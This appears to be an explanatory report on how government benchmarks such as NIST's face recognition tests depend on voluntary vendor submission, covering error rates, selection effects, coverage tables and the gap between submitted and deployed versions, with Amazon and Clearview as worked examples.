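# Voluntary vendor submission and selection effects in government-run AI benchmarking

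## How government tests of submitted AI systems work

Governments often learn how well AI systems perform by inviting the companies that make them to submit one for testing. This is called voluntary submission, because the company decides whether to take part and which system to submit. Voluntary tests of face recognition are long-running and well documented. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the US Commerce Department, started its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) in 2000 and now publishes every company's results by name.

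NIST's face technology tests are meant to help US government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use the technology, according to its overview page, *Face Technology Evaluations*. Many public and private customers treat a NIST evaluation as a minimum or require one, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?*. FedScoop reported that operators at US Customs and Border Protection rely on NIST's evaluations of the algorithms they use.

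A ministry or police force that looks up a vendor and finds an error rate of a fraction of one percent learns only that one piece of software, chosen by the vendor, made errors at that rate on one collection of photographs at one setting. Applying that result to the product it is buying requires further inferences, any of which could be wrong. It helps to know how the software works, what the error rates measure and what NIST does with a submission to see where those inferences can fail.

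### From a photograph to a decision

A face recognition program first uses a neural network (software that has learned its task from examples) to turn each photograph into a list of numbers called a feature vector, which NIST's documents also call a template. Much simpler code then compares two feature vectors and returns a single number, the similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system reports a match.

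*State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of NIST slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, stresses that no standard governs the feature vectors or the scores. Each developer keeps its network a trade secret and picks its own scale. Some scores run from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100 or into the thousands. A score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. The slides give results for two photographs of John Lennon taken some years apart. A 2022 algorithm from the company Paravision scored the pair at 0.383, which is a strong match because fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score as high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the same pair higher, at 0.562, but this was a failed match because about one pair of strangers in 500 would score as high on its scale.

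Face recognition has two main uses. In one-to-one comparison, or verification, the system checks whether a traveler is the person in the passport. In one-to-many search, or identification, it compares one photograph with everyone in a database (the "gallery") and returns a list of candidates. In both, the buyer, as the system's owner, sets the threshold as a matter of policy, and every published error rate depends on that threshold.

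### The four error rates

One-to-one comparison can go wrong in two ways. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system rejects, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Take a toy test with ten pairs of each kind. The same-person pairs score 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.47. The different-person pairs score 0.66, 0.58, 0.52, 0.46, 0.41, 0.36, 0.33, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.15. The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly:

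| Threshold | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.70 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

The software is the same in every row, and the setting its owner should choose depends on the job. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000) contrasts a cash machine with a door to a secure area. At the cash machine, the bank mostly wants to avoid annoying its customers and can tolerate more false matches. At the door, the priorities are reversed.

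Either rate alone means very little, since anyone can make one look excellent by letting the other get worse. NIST therefore fixes one rate and reports the other. For instance, Grother, Ngan and Watson show that the false non-match rate of algorithms from Rank One Computing, a Denver company, fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023, with the threshold set each time so that one different-person pair in a million would match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) specifies that the two people in a different-person pair should be alike in sex, age and ethnicity. Pairing people at random would put many easy cases into the test and make the software look more accurate than it is.

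Searches have their own two error rates. Say the tester enrolls 1,000 people in a database, then runs 200 searches with new photographs of people who are in it and 200 with photographs of people who are not. If 12 of the first 200 searches fail to return the right person at or above the threshold, the false negative identification rate is 6%. If 4 of the other 200 return anyone at or above the threshold, the false positive identification rate is 2%. Each of these searches counts once, however many wrong people it returns.

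Searching is harder than comparing, because the software has to give a low score to every stranger in the database. If f is the false match rate for one comparison and N the number of people enrolled, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for an absent person returns somebody is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in a million and 1,000 people enrolled, that is about 0.1%. With 1.6 million people it is about 80%. A threshold that works well at a passport gate could be useless in a national police database. (The formula is only a guide. Some algorithms adjust their scores for the size of the database, and some do not search by making N separate comparisons.)

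Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) do the same arithmetic in reverse in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. They use a gallery of 12 million people and 331,201 searches for people who were not in it, which amounts to almost 4 trillion comparisons. If one search in 400 raises a false alarm, there are about 828 false alarms, or about one for every 5 billion comparisons.

The results also show how much the threshold matters. With no threshold and good portrait photographs, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. That is the relevant figure for a detective who will review the candidates anyway. The results for systems that run without human review use a much stricter threshold, at which only one in a thousand searches for someone not in the database may return anyone. The two best algorithms then missed between 3% and 5% of the people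 they should have found, and the rest of the leading group missed more than 8%. Misses rise steeply at strict settings because a threshold high enough to exclude twins and lookalikes also excludes genuine matches that score low because of ageing or a poor photograph.

So a vendor could accurately quote a miss rate of 0.1% or of several percent from the same report. A buyer told that an algorithm is "99.5% accurate" should ask how big the database was and what false positive rate went with that figure, two of the questions that Grother, Ngan and Watson suggest.

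### What NIST does with a submission

A developer that wants NIST to test its face recognition software first signs the *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), described here in its version for one-to-many search. Companies, research institutes and universities can enter, but not anonymously. Someone authorized to commit the organization must sign on paper and attach a business card. The developer can withdraw without any record of having taken part until NIST receives its software. After that, NIST will publish all the results it obtains under the developer's name.

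Acme then has to make its software fit a fixed interface. For one-to-one comparison, *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) defines a handful of C++ functions that NIST's test program will call. One starts the software. Another takes one or more photographs of a person and returns a feature vector, in whatever format Acme likes. A third takes two feature vectors and returns a score. Because NIST only needs to call these functions, Acme can keep its methods secret by sending a compiled library, which contains machine code but not the human-readable source. The software may typically take no more than 1.5 seconds on one processor core to make a feature vector from a photograph of modest size, and a tenth of a millisecond to compare two vectors. Acme encrypts the file and sends it under a name ending in a three-digit sequence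 number, which will appear next to the company's name in the results.

Submitted software goes through validation, timing, full evaluation, report generation and publication, in that order, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It has to get through each step to reach the next.

To validate a submission, NIST runs a small set of sample images that Acme has already run on its own computers and checks whether the outputs are identical. If they differ, Acme can fix the problem or ask NIST to proceed anyway. Passing shows that the file behaves at NIST as it did at Acme, but not that Acme's customers run the same file. The agreement's only provision on this point is that the submission need not be in commercial use.

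If the software is too slow or crashes, NIST stops and asks for a better version. It does not post accuracy results for slow software, but it reserves the right to announce that it received the software and that the software could not finish.

NIST runs the full evaluation on sequestered data, which developers never see. The 2021 search test used six such collections: frontal mugshots, profile mugshots, webcam pictures, visa-style portraits, photographs from airport immigration lanes and photographs from registered-traveler kiosks. Acme's software may not learn from any of them, because face recognition software nearly always ships as a finished product and stays fixed until the next upgrade, so NIST considers a test that let it adapt less like real use. The software also may not contact a server. If NIST detects an attempt, it will stop all of Acme's tests and delete all of Acme's reports.

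Phillips and colleagues argue that testing a system on images its developer has already seen measures only how well the developer can tune it to that particular data set. Keeping the test images secret prevents developers from tuning to them directly, though a developer who enters repeatedly still learns something from each score.

At the end, NIST regenerates the whole report with Acme's figures added, so readers can compare every developer on the same images. Acme may use the results in its advertising as long as it adds a sentence saying that NIST endorses no product or company. It may submit a new version four calendar months later.

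This procedure took shape over about three decades. FERET, a government program of the 1990s, gave research groups one set of face images for developing their systems and tested them on another that they had not seen. NIST's history page, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, describes the later rounds. FRVT 2000 tested all systems on one standard database and separately assessed how usable the products were for access control. FRVT 2002 ruled out manual intervention. In FRVT 2006 the government supplied both the sequestered data and the computing environment. The 2010 round, called the Multiple Biometric Evaluation, introduced the methods that NIST used again in FRVT 2013, which ran from July 2012 to the end of 2013. Developers had to wait years between rounds until February 2017, when NIST moved to a continuous test, open to new algorithms at any time (SecureIDNews, *NIST launches ongoing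 face recognition test to evaluate accuracy*, 2017). In 2023 NIST split the program in two (Biometric Update, *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*). Tests of who is in a picture became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), and tests of other properties, such as a person's age or signs of tampering, became the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE). The rules for taking part did not change.

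### Technology, scenario and operational tests

In the Acme example, NIST runs the whole test on its own computers, using photographs taken earlier for another purpose. Phillips and colleagues call this a technology test and distinguish it from two other kinds of test that are closer to real use.

A technology test is inexpensive to run, scales to millions of images, and gives every developer the same material, so the comparison is fair and NIST can repeat it. However, it leaves out the cameras and people involved in real use. Some border gates, for example, reject a blurred photograph and ask the traveler to try again, while others accept any photograph and have more failed matches later. A buyer can't learn from a test on stored photographs how often the camera would have rejected an image, or what a human reviewer would do with the software's answer.

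In a scenario test, volunteers use complete systems, including cameras, in a staged setting such as a mock boarding gate. The tester can change the lighting or the instructions and observe the effect. But people and their behavior vary between runs, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Grother, Ngan and Watson also note that cost and time usually limit the test to a few hundred volunteers. That is far too few to measure the very low false match rates that security agencies care about.

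An operational test measures one live system with its ordinary users. Phillips and colleagues give the example of testing how system X performs on people entering secure building Y. For whoever runs building Y, this is the most relevant evidence, but it is awkward to collect. The owner has to add measuring equipment to a working system, and even then nobody knows which of the people who passed were impostors. For example, FedScoop reported the border agency's own figure of a 98% average match rate for its entry and exit system, which measures how often the system recognized travelers but not how often it would have accepted the wrong person.

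NIST's face recognition program consists mainly of technology tests. Its published rates are very good evidence of how two algorithms compare on the same photographs, but weaker evidence of how either will perform at a particular gate.

### Governments now test general-purpose models too

Governments have also begun to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike face recognition software, which does one job, these models can write programs, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The testing bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a US center, CAISSI, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Here too, companies largely choose whether to take part. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that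 the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models in the summer of 2026.

NIST has extended the format of its face tests to general AI models almost unchanged. In July 2026 it announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers volunteer models for testing on sequestered data. In the first tasks, models that handle both images and text analyze pictures from quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST cautioned that scores on so few tasks do not predict how a model will perform in all its real uses.

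### The target population, and four ways to miss it

That caution applies to any test, and a standard way to make it precise is to define the target population, which is the set of systems, weighted by use, that a test result is meant to describe. The target population depends on who is using the result. For a police force buying one product, it is the version its officers will run. For a legislature that wants to know how accurate face recognition is in general, it is every system in use, with a system that handles a million searches a day counting far more than one that handles ten. A published result can differ from the result for its target population in four ways.

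One is who takes part. In a hypothetical market, four products handle 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of all searches, and the makers of the three smaller ones volunteer. Coverage, the share of the target population that was tested, is then only half, even though three of the four products were tested. If the three tested products miss 1%, 2% and 1% of the people they should find, and the untested market leader misses 5%, the tested products average a 1.3% miss rate, weighted by use, while the whole market averages about 3.2%. Statisticians call a gap like this a selection effect, in which the tested systems differ from the ones the test is meant to describe because of how they were chosen. The gap could as easily run the other way, if the untested product were the best, and the test results alone cannot show which is the case.

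The vendor also decides which version to submit. Even if every vendor took part, a submitted version could be a research prototype, or a slower and more accurate build than the one customers use.

A developer who can submit a system many times can keep any change that raises the score, including changes that help only on the tester's images. NIST says it makes developers wait between submissions partly to limit this tuning to the test and partly because of the cost of computing time.

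Lastly, the conditions of the test may differ from those of use. In the 2021 search report, the leading algorithms were nearly perfect on good portraits but often failed on more than 20% of searches with the kiosk photographs, in which many travelers were looking down or had part of their face outside the frame. Error rates also depend on who is in the database. In one result in NIST's guide to its demographics leaderboard, false positives were about 200 times as common in searches for East Asian women as in searches for Eastern European women. Part of the difference arose because the gallery held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so searches for East Asian women had more chances of a false match. If false matches rise roughly in proportion to the number of similar people enrolled, this would explain a factor of three or four, and most of the rest would come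 from the algorithm's weaker ability to tell East Asian women apart. NIST warns against applying these false positive rates to other galleries. A police force with a different mix of people in its database would get different rates from the same algorithm at the same threshold.

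## Who takes part, and what can be said about those who do not

To find out how many of the systems in use a set of test results covers, a tester has to start from a list of those systems, because the results page doesn't list products whose makers never entered them.

### Drawing up a coverage table

A coverage table sets the products in use against the products tested. Suppose a state wants to know how often its police forces' face searches miss someone who is in the database. It first picks a unit of use and a period, here searches run in one year. It then takes the names of the products from contracts, invoices and the forces' own logs, and not from NIST's leaderboard. For each product it notes the number of searches and whether the developer entered the relevant test. A one-to-one result doesn't count here, since searching is harder. Searches that nobody can trace to a product get a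 row of their own. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Product | Searches in the year | In the one-to-many test? | Miss rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45,000 | Yes | 0.10% |
| B | 25,000 | Yes | 0.38% |
| C | 20,000 | One-to-one only | Unknown |
| D | 7,000 | No | Unknown |
| Unidentified | 3,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

Only two of the four products named in the table took the test, but they handle 70,000 of the 100,000 searches, so coverage is 70%. On average, weighted by use, they miss 0.2% of the people they should find. Testing C as well would raise coverage the most, to 90%, compared with 77% for D.

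The second column is the hard one to fill because vendors rarely publish how much their customers use a product. The number of contracts is a poor substitute, since one border agency may run more searches than fifty small police departments.

### How much of the industry did NIST test?

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* identification report (September 2019) gives results for 203 prototype algorithms from 51 commercial developers and one university. NIST called this "a substantial majority of the face recognition industry" but did not give the industry's size.

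NIST's report on demographic differences, published three months after the identification report, covered 189 algorithms from 99 vendors, according to Privacy SOS, a blog of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts. If those 99 included all 52 organizations in the identification report, the 52 made up just over half. Some of the other vendors may have sold only one-to-one software or entered the business later, so NIST's phrase could still be fair for developers that offered large searches in 2018. Nobody can confirm this without a list of those developers.

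The number of participants is a little uncertain. The September 2019 report credits the first 127 algorithms to 41 developers, but NIST's earlier report on them credits the same number to 45. Another 76 algorithms came from 42 developers in October 2018. NIST wrote that seven developers had dropped out by then and nine had joined, but 41 minus seven plus nine is 43. Mergers or different ways of counting subsidiaries might explain these gaps. A coverage table that lists developers by name avoids the problem.

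About one developer in six left the evaluation within a few months, after NIST had given participants technical feedback on the earlier phases. NIST did not explain the departures. Any caused by poor results would have made the remaining pool look better, while a departure because a competitor bought the company might have had no such effect. Newcomers also change the pool. In February 2020 NIST added 38 algorithms from 31 developers, eleven of them new to the one-to-many track. A fall in the average error rate from one edition to the next therefore reflects both better software and a change in which companies took part.

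Coverage can be low even when a large majority of developers take part, as the earlier example of the untested market leader showed. A developer can also rank near the top with few or no customers. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) described TrueSight Laboratories as a "mystery" American developer that had stormed the one-to-many leaderboard, but its rank is no evidence of how widely its algorithm is used. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the NIST scientist who leads much of this work, lists the benchmarks as open to developers worldwide and notes that they are neither certification nor procurement. NIST built the pool of developers to compare algorithms, not to represent any country's market.

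Any statement about which vendors a benchmark covers also needs a date, because vendors join at different times. NIST relaunched its one-to-many fingerprint test in 2025 after a gap of 13 years, and in September 2025 the ranking included only two companies, Tech5 and Innovatrics (Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1-to-N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*). By May 2026, 11 organizations were taking part, according to Neurotechnology, which makes fingerprint software. Thales, a large French supplier of identity systems, made its first submission since the relaunch only around the middle of 2026 (Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST's FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark*).

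### Weak entrants as well as strong ones

In face recognition, the pool of volunteers includes a good deal of weak software that no agency uses, although the usual worry about volunteers is that they are better than everyone else. NIST accepts products that are not on sale, and in 2018 it let each developer send up to seven prototypes. The miss rates NIST reported for a given scenario ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%. One of NEC's prototypes created feature vectors much faster than its best one but missed twenty times as many people.

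A plain average over the 203 algorithms would give a company with seven entries seven times the weight of a company with one, and count a laboratory experiment the same as a product that police use every day. So the direction of the selection effect depends partly on how the results are summarized. The top ten may make the market look better than it is, while the average of all entrants may make it look worse.

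Two organizations drew opposite conclusions from NIST's demographic report of December 2019 because they focused on different algorithms. On Privacy SOS, Lauren Chambers, a technology fellow at the ACLU of Massachusetts, emphasized that most algorithms made at least ten times as many false matches for Black women as for white men. She concluded that legislatures should halt government use of the technology. Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro replied in *The Critics Were Wrong*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. They looked at the most accurate algorithms, found the differences small or undetectable, and argued that governments should use only these. They pointed out that much of the rest came from anyone who chose to submit, including small research groups whose software had never been used outside the laboratory. The worst algorithms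 rejected as many as 99% of same-person pairs.

Both sides reported the data correctly but described different populations. Chambers counted every algorithm once, while McLaughlin and Castro described what a careful buyer could obtain. Neither weighted the algorithms by use, which NIST's data would not have made possible. If police forces buy mostly from the top of the table, the failings of most algorithms affect few people, but if they keep old contracts or choose on price, the results of the best algorithms offer little reassurance. Procurement records, unlike a better analysis of NIST's data, could show which algorithms police forces use.

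The available data also limited which leading algorithms McLaughlin and Castro could compare. They started with the twenty that missed the fewest people in searches, but NIST had published results by race and sex for only ten of those. For one-to-one comparison, they had data on 17 of the top twenty. Two of the 17 came from Hikvision and Dahua, Chinese companies whose surveillance equipment US federal agencies may not buy under a 2018 law, so the leading algorithms are not all ones that an American agency can buy.

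ITIF also gave an example from San Diego, where law enforcement ran 25,102 searches against 1.8 million mugshots in 2018. If every person searched for had been in the database, an algorithm with NEC's miss rate of 0.12% would have failed to rank the right person first about 30 times. This is a reasonable estimate for NEC's prototype on good photographs, but assessing San Diego's actual record would require the error rate of the product it used. ITIF notes that the city's agencies did not track how well the searches worked, so San Diego could have reported its number of searches in a coverage table but not its number of errors.

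NIST also keeps some of the weakest software out. From the fall of 2019, developers had to show high accuracy in the one-to-one track before they could enter the one-to-many track. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST set a new minimum accuracy for new participants in October 2026. This lets NIST avoid running enormous searches with software that would obviously do badly, but it also changes what an average means. If ten algorithms miss 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 11, 30 and 40% of the people they should find, their average miss rate is 10%. Removing the last two lowers the average to 3.75%, even though no algorithm has improved.

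Because the October 2026 rule applies to new participants, the track may for a while include algorithms that entered under different conditions. The best or tenth-best algorithm would therefore show a trend across those years better than the average would. Under the rule, a product may also be missing from the search results because its maker tried and failed to qualify. A buyer can look for a low score in the one-to-one results, which cover many more algorithms. There were more than 350 in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

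A pool of volunteers is good enough for some purposes, such as showing that a technology is feasible. In 2025 Australia published the results of its Age Assurance Technology Trial, which examined ways to check a person's age online. A British certification body ran the trial and assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors that had chosen to take part. It concluded that age checks could work privately, efficiently and effectively in Australia. A handful of good systems can establish this, even if many poor ones were never submitted.

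The country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, raises the different question of how often a 15-year-old gets past the check on the platform she wants to use. Platforms choose their own methods, so a coverage table would have a row for each check that platforms run, weighted by the number of people who go through it. The trial's results could fill in some of those rows, but a vendor with a poor product had little reason to volunteer, and the count of 48 vendors doesn't show how many users their products check.

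### Amazon and Clearview AI

Amazon's Rekognition is the best-known product missing from the NIST tests. Amazon launched this image analysis service in 2016 and sells it through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. In May 2018 the ACLU published records showing that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, and the police in Orlando, Florida, were using Rekognition, so any assessment of police face recognition in those places would have had to include it. Privacy SOS pointed out that Amazon submitted nothing to any of the three parts of the test that NIST reported on in 2019.

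Amazon gave technical reasons for not taking part. In January 2019 Matt Wood, then general manager of artificial intelligence at AWS, argued that the NIST test suited a simple model that could run in isolation, whereas Rekognition combined several models and data processing systems (Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*). Amazon also said that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside AWS, and that testing its components separately would not reproduce what customers experienced.

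Amazon could probably have produced a version of its software for NIST with some engineering work. Under NIST's rules, submitted software may not contact a server, and NIST could not easily make an exception, because photographs sent to Amazon's computers would no longer be sequestered. But Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they expected developers to be able to separate the core algorithm from the product around it, and Chambers replied to Amazon that 99 other vendors had done so, including Microsoft, Toshiba and IDEMIA. Microsoft is the most relevant example, because it also sold face recognition through a cloud service, and its prototypes were among the most accurate in the September 2019 report. Amazon's better argument was that a version made for NIST might have differed from its service, but the same was true of many other companies' submissions.

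Amazon offered its own evidence instead. Its staff compared photographs from parliamentary websites with Megaface, a large research collection of faces, and found no false matches at a confidence threshold of 99%, the level Amazon recommended for police work. But Biometric Update's account gives no miss rate, and a strict enough threshold will eliminate false matches in any system. The ACLU of Northern California had used the default threshold of 80% in July 2018 when it compared members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them. The two results are compatible, but neither could replace a NIST score, which covers both false matches and misses.

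In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of the service for a year, and in 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. It did later submit a related product, Rekognition Face Liveness, to iBeta, a commercial laboratory in Colorado (iBeta, 2023). The product checks that a camera is pointed at a live person and not at a photograph or a mask. The testers used an Android phone connected to Amazon's cloud software. They made 150 attacks with each of five kinds of fake, or 750 in all, and none succeeded. If the attacks were independent, this result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% overall, or about 2% for any one kind of fake.

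The iBeta test shows that an outside laboratory can examine a cloud service in roughly the form its customers use. The test covered Rekognition's ability to check for a live face, not how well it tells people apart. There appears to be no public record of Amazon entering NIST's face recognition tracks since 2019. NIST names every participant, so a buyer can check the current list.

Clearview AI, a New York company, searches a database of billions of photographs that it copied from websites. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it within the past year, but Clearview did not enter the NIST tests until 2021. It placed in the top ten of nearly 100 developers in that November's one-to-many results, Hill reported. The July 2024 one-to-many report included a new Clearview algorithm (Biometric Update's *NIST facial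 recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers*).

Clearview was absent from NIST's testing in 2020 but scored well a year later. Its absence did not prove that its algorithm was bad, and the later score doesn't show how accurate the earlier version was. Clearview may have had strong software all along, or it may have waited to submit until it did. In the meantime, hundreds of agencies used a product with no NIST result.

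### Testing companies without their consent

A tester can evaluate a product without an invitation if anyone with an account can buy it. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) sent photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to the online services of five companies. They measured gender classification, in which software labels a single face male or female, not face recognition.

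Three of the companies, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii, had already been through an audit on the same photographs in 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru had published those results in *Gender Shades* (2018). Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American company, were new. The largest errors were for women with darker skin:

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
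| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Over all the photographs, Amazon's error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%. Neither made any errors on men with lighter skin.

The second column shows that in 2018 the two companies left out of the first audit, Amazon and Kairos, did much worse than the three included in it. However, Amazon and Kairos did about as well on their first test as the other three had done on theirs. The gap seems to have come largely from what those three companies did after the first audit, when all of them released new versions. Some of their improvement may have been particular to these photographs, which the companies could obtain. The researchers chose all five companies, so self-selection does not explain the difference. Publicly naming companies with poor results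 may lead them to improve their products, and an untested product can then fall behind even if it started out no worse.

Wood objected that the researchers had used facial analysis as a proxy for Rekognition's face recognition, which relied on different technology and training data. The objection was correct, so the 31.4% cannot go into a police force's coverage table. Wood also complained that they had not stated their confidence threshold and had missed a version that Amazon released in November 2018 (Biometric Update). Problems like these are hard to avoid when the company doesn't cooperate. Testers can examine the version on sale, which is an advantage, but they see only what the service returns, and the company may replace that version before the results come out. The images also go to the company's computers, so testers can't count on them staying secret for the next round.

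### Is silence a sign of low quality?

Chambers treated Amazon's absence as evidence that the company cared more about its reputation than about independent checks, and suggested that Amazon might have reason to worry. Economists have formalized this inference. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyze sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it for free.

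Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 gains by proving their quality. Once those sellers have disclosed, the silent ones are all between 0 and 0.5, and buyers expect only 0.25 from them. Now every seller above 0.25 gains by disclosing, and so on. The process stops only when all but the very worst have disclosed, so buyers can safely assume that any seller who hasn't is of the lowest quality.

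*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) added a cost of disclosure, c. Let t be the quality at which a seller is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosing earns that seller t − c and staying silent earns t/2, the average quality of the silent sellers, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, sellers below 0.2 stay out, and the test misses the bottom fifth, whose average quality is 0.1. If c is 0.5 or more, practically nobody discloses.

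NIST charges no fee, but taking part still has a cost, because developers have to adapt their software to NIST's interface and NIST will publish a bad score under the company's name. A company whose product depends on a cloud service might face a higher cost than the rest, and if buyers knew this, its absence would be weaker evidence of a bad product. If its c were 0.3, for example, it would stay out at any quality below 0.6, and buyers would infer an average quality of 0.3.

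The argument makes other assumptions that matter for face recognition. Buyers have to notice that a vendor is absent, which they won't do if they never look at the leaderboard. The vendor has to know roughly how it would score, and the score has to affect sales. If a police department picks a service because it is cheap and already connected to its other software, an excellent vendor gains little by proving its accuracy, and may stay out for the same reason as a poor one. The argument also assumes that vendors submit the product they sell, but NIST lets them submit prototypes.

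The argument is strongest where customers insist on a result. NIST has acknowledged in its fingerprint program that developers often face outside pressure to participate. A vendor that bids for contracts requiring a NIST evaluation has to take part to compete for them, so its absence would be informative. Amazon had a large business that did not depend on such contracts, and taking part would plausibly have required extra engineering work. Its absence should lower a buyer's estimate of Rekognition somewhat, but it is far from enough to show that the product was among the worst.

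Testers can also make a bad result less damaging by withholding developers' names. NIST allowed this in a 2016 test of face recognition for child exploitation investigations, according to its *CHEXIA-FACE 2016 Concept and API*. Anonymity may attract developers who would otherwise stay away, and so give a fuller picture of what the technology can do. But anonymous scores don't help buyers, who can't match them to products.

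### Putting bounds on the missing vendors

When a product's error rate is unknown, a tester can still work out how much it could change the overall figure, using only the lowest and highest plausible values for that rate. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for surveys and other data with missing answers.

In the coverage table above, the tested products account for 70% of use and have an error rate of 0.2%. Suppose the other 30% has an error rate between 0.1% and 5%. The overall rate is then between 0.17% (0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 0.1%) and 1.64% (0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 5%). An estimate from the tested products alone would be 0.2%, close to the bottom of that range.

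The width of the range is the untested share multiplied by the spread of plausible values, here 0.3 × 4.9 = 1.47 percentage points. Testing more photographs with products A and B would not narrow it, but testing product C would raise coverage to 90%. If C had an error rate of 1%, the overall rate would then lie between 0.35% and 0.84%, a range one third as wide as the original.

The upper limit of 5% is a judgment, and most of the result depends on it. Some entrants in the 2019 report missed more than half of the people they should have found, so a cautious analyst might allow the untested products an error rate of 50%, and the overall rate could then be as high as 15.14%. Evidence that police had rejected products that weak during procurement would justify a lower limit. The disclosure argument can raise the lower bound from 0.17% to 0.2%, if the analyst accepts that the untested vendors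 are no better on average than the tested ones. That is a strong assumption for a small gain, because almost all of the uncertainty is in the upper bound.

Often the buyer only needs to know whether the overall miss rate is acceptable, not the range it could fall in. Suppose the state will accept a rate of up to 1%. The tested products contribute 0.14 percentage points, which leaves 0.86 for the untested products, C and D. These handle the remaining 30% of searches, so their average miss rate would have to be more than about 2.9% to break the limit. The state can then consider whether C and D are likely to be that bad, and if it can't rule that out, it can require a test result before renewing their contracts.

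## Making sure the system tested is the system in use

The "yes" beside a product in a coverage table shows only that its maker entered the test, possibly with a different product. Product A's miss rate of 0.10% could belong to software that no police force has installed. The tester therefore has to check whether the submitted version (the software the company handed over) matches the deployed version (the software customers use).

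NIST doesn't claim that the algorithms it tests are the ones in use. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the algorithms in NIST's study of demographic differences as prototypes "not necessarily available as mature integrable products". In its September 2019 identification report, NIST advised buyers to find out whether their installed software was older than the prototypes it had tested, and to ask suppliers for the latest version. It also suggested that police could revisit unsolved cases, because newer software might find people whom earlier searches had missed.

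### How the two versions come apart

The simplest difference between the system tested and the system in use is age, because developers keep sending NIST new versions while customers keep using the one they installed. In a gallery of 12 million people, an algorithm that NEC submitted in June 2018 failed to rank the right person first in 3.20% of searches, while one it submitted that October failed in 0.31%. A police force that used the June algorithm but read the October result would expect about a tenth of the misses it got.

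To upgrade, an agency generally has to convert every enrolled photograph again for the new version. The slowest algorithms in the 2019 report took nearly a second per photograph on one processor core. At that speed, 12 million photographs would take about 139 days on one core, or less than a day and a half on a hundred. Budgets, contracts and the agency's own testing probably cause longer delays than the computing. A newer version also isn't always better, as Microsoft's miss rate on the same task rose from 0.45% to 0.52% between June and October.

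Speed is another reason for a company to have several versions. NEC's June algorithm was much faster than the October one, so the gap between them may partly reflect a choice of speed over accuracy, not just four months of progress. Dermalog, a German company, submitted one algorithm that could search 12 million people in under a thousandth of a second, and another that was much slower but much more accurate. A customer with heavy traffic or a small computing budget might reasonably buy the fast one, even though the vendor's best published score would come from the slow one.

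Even the same algorithm can behave differently once a customer has installed it. The integrator, the company that builds the algorithm into a working system, may set a different threshold from the one used to calculate the published error rate. The system may also crop or compress each photograph before the algorithm receives it. The vendor may update the product after the test, and a customer using a cloud service might not notice.

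### The border agency's older algorithm

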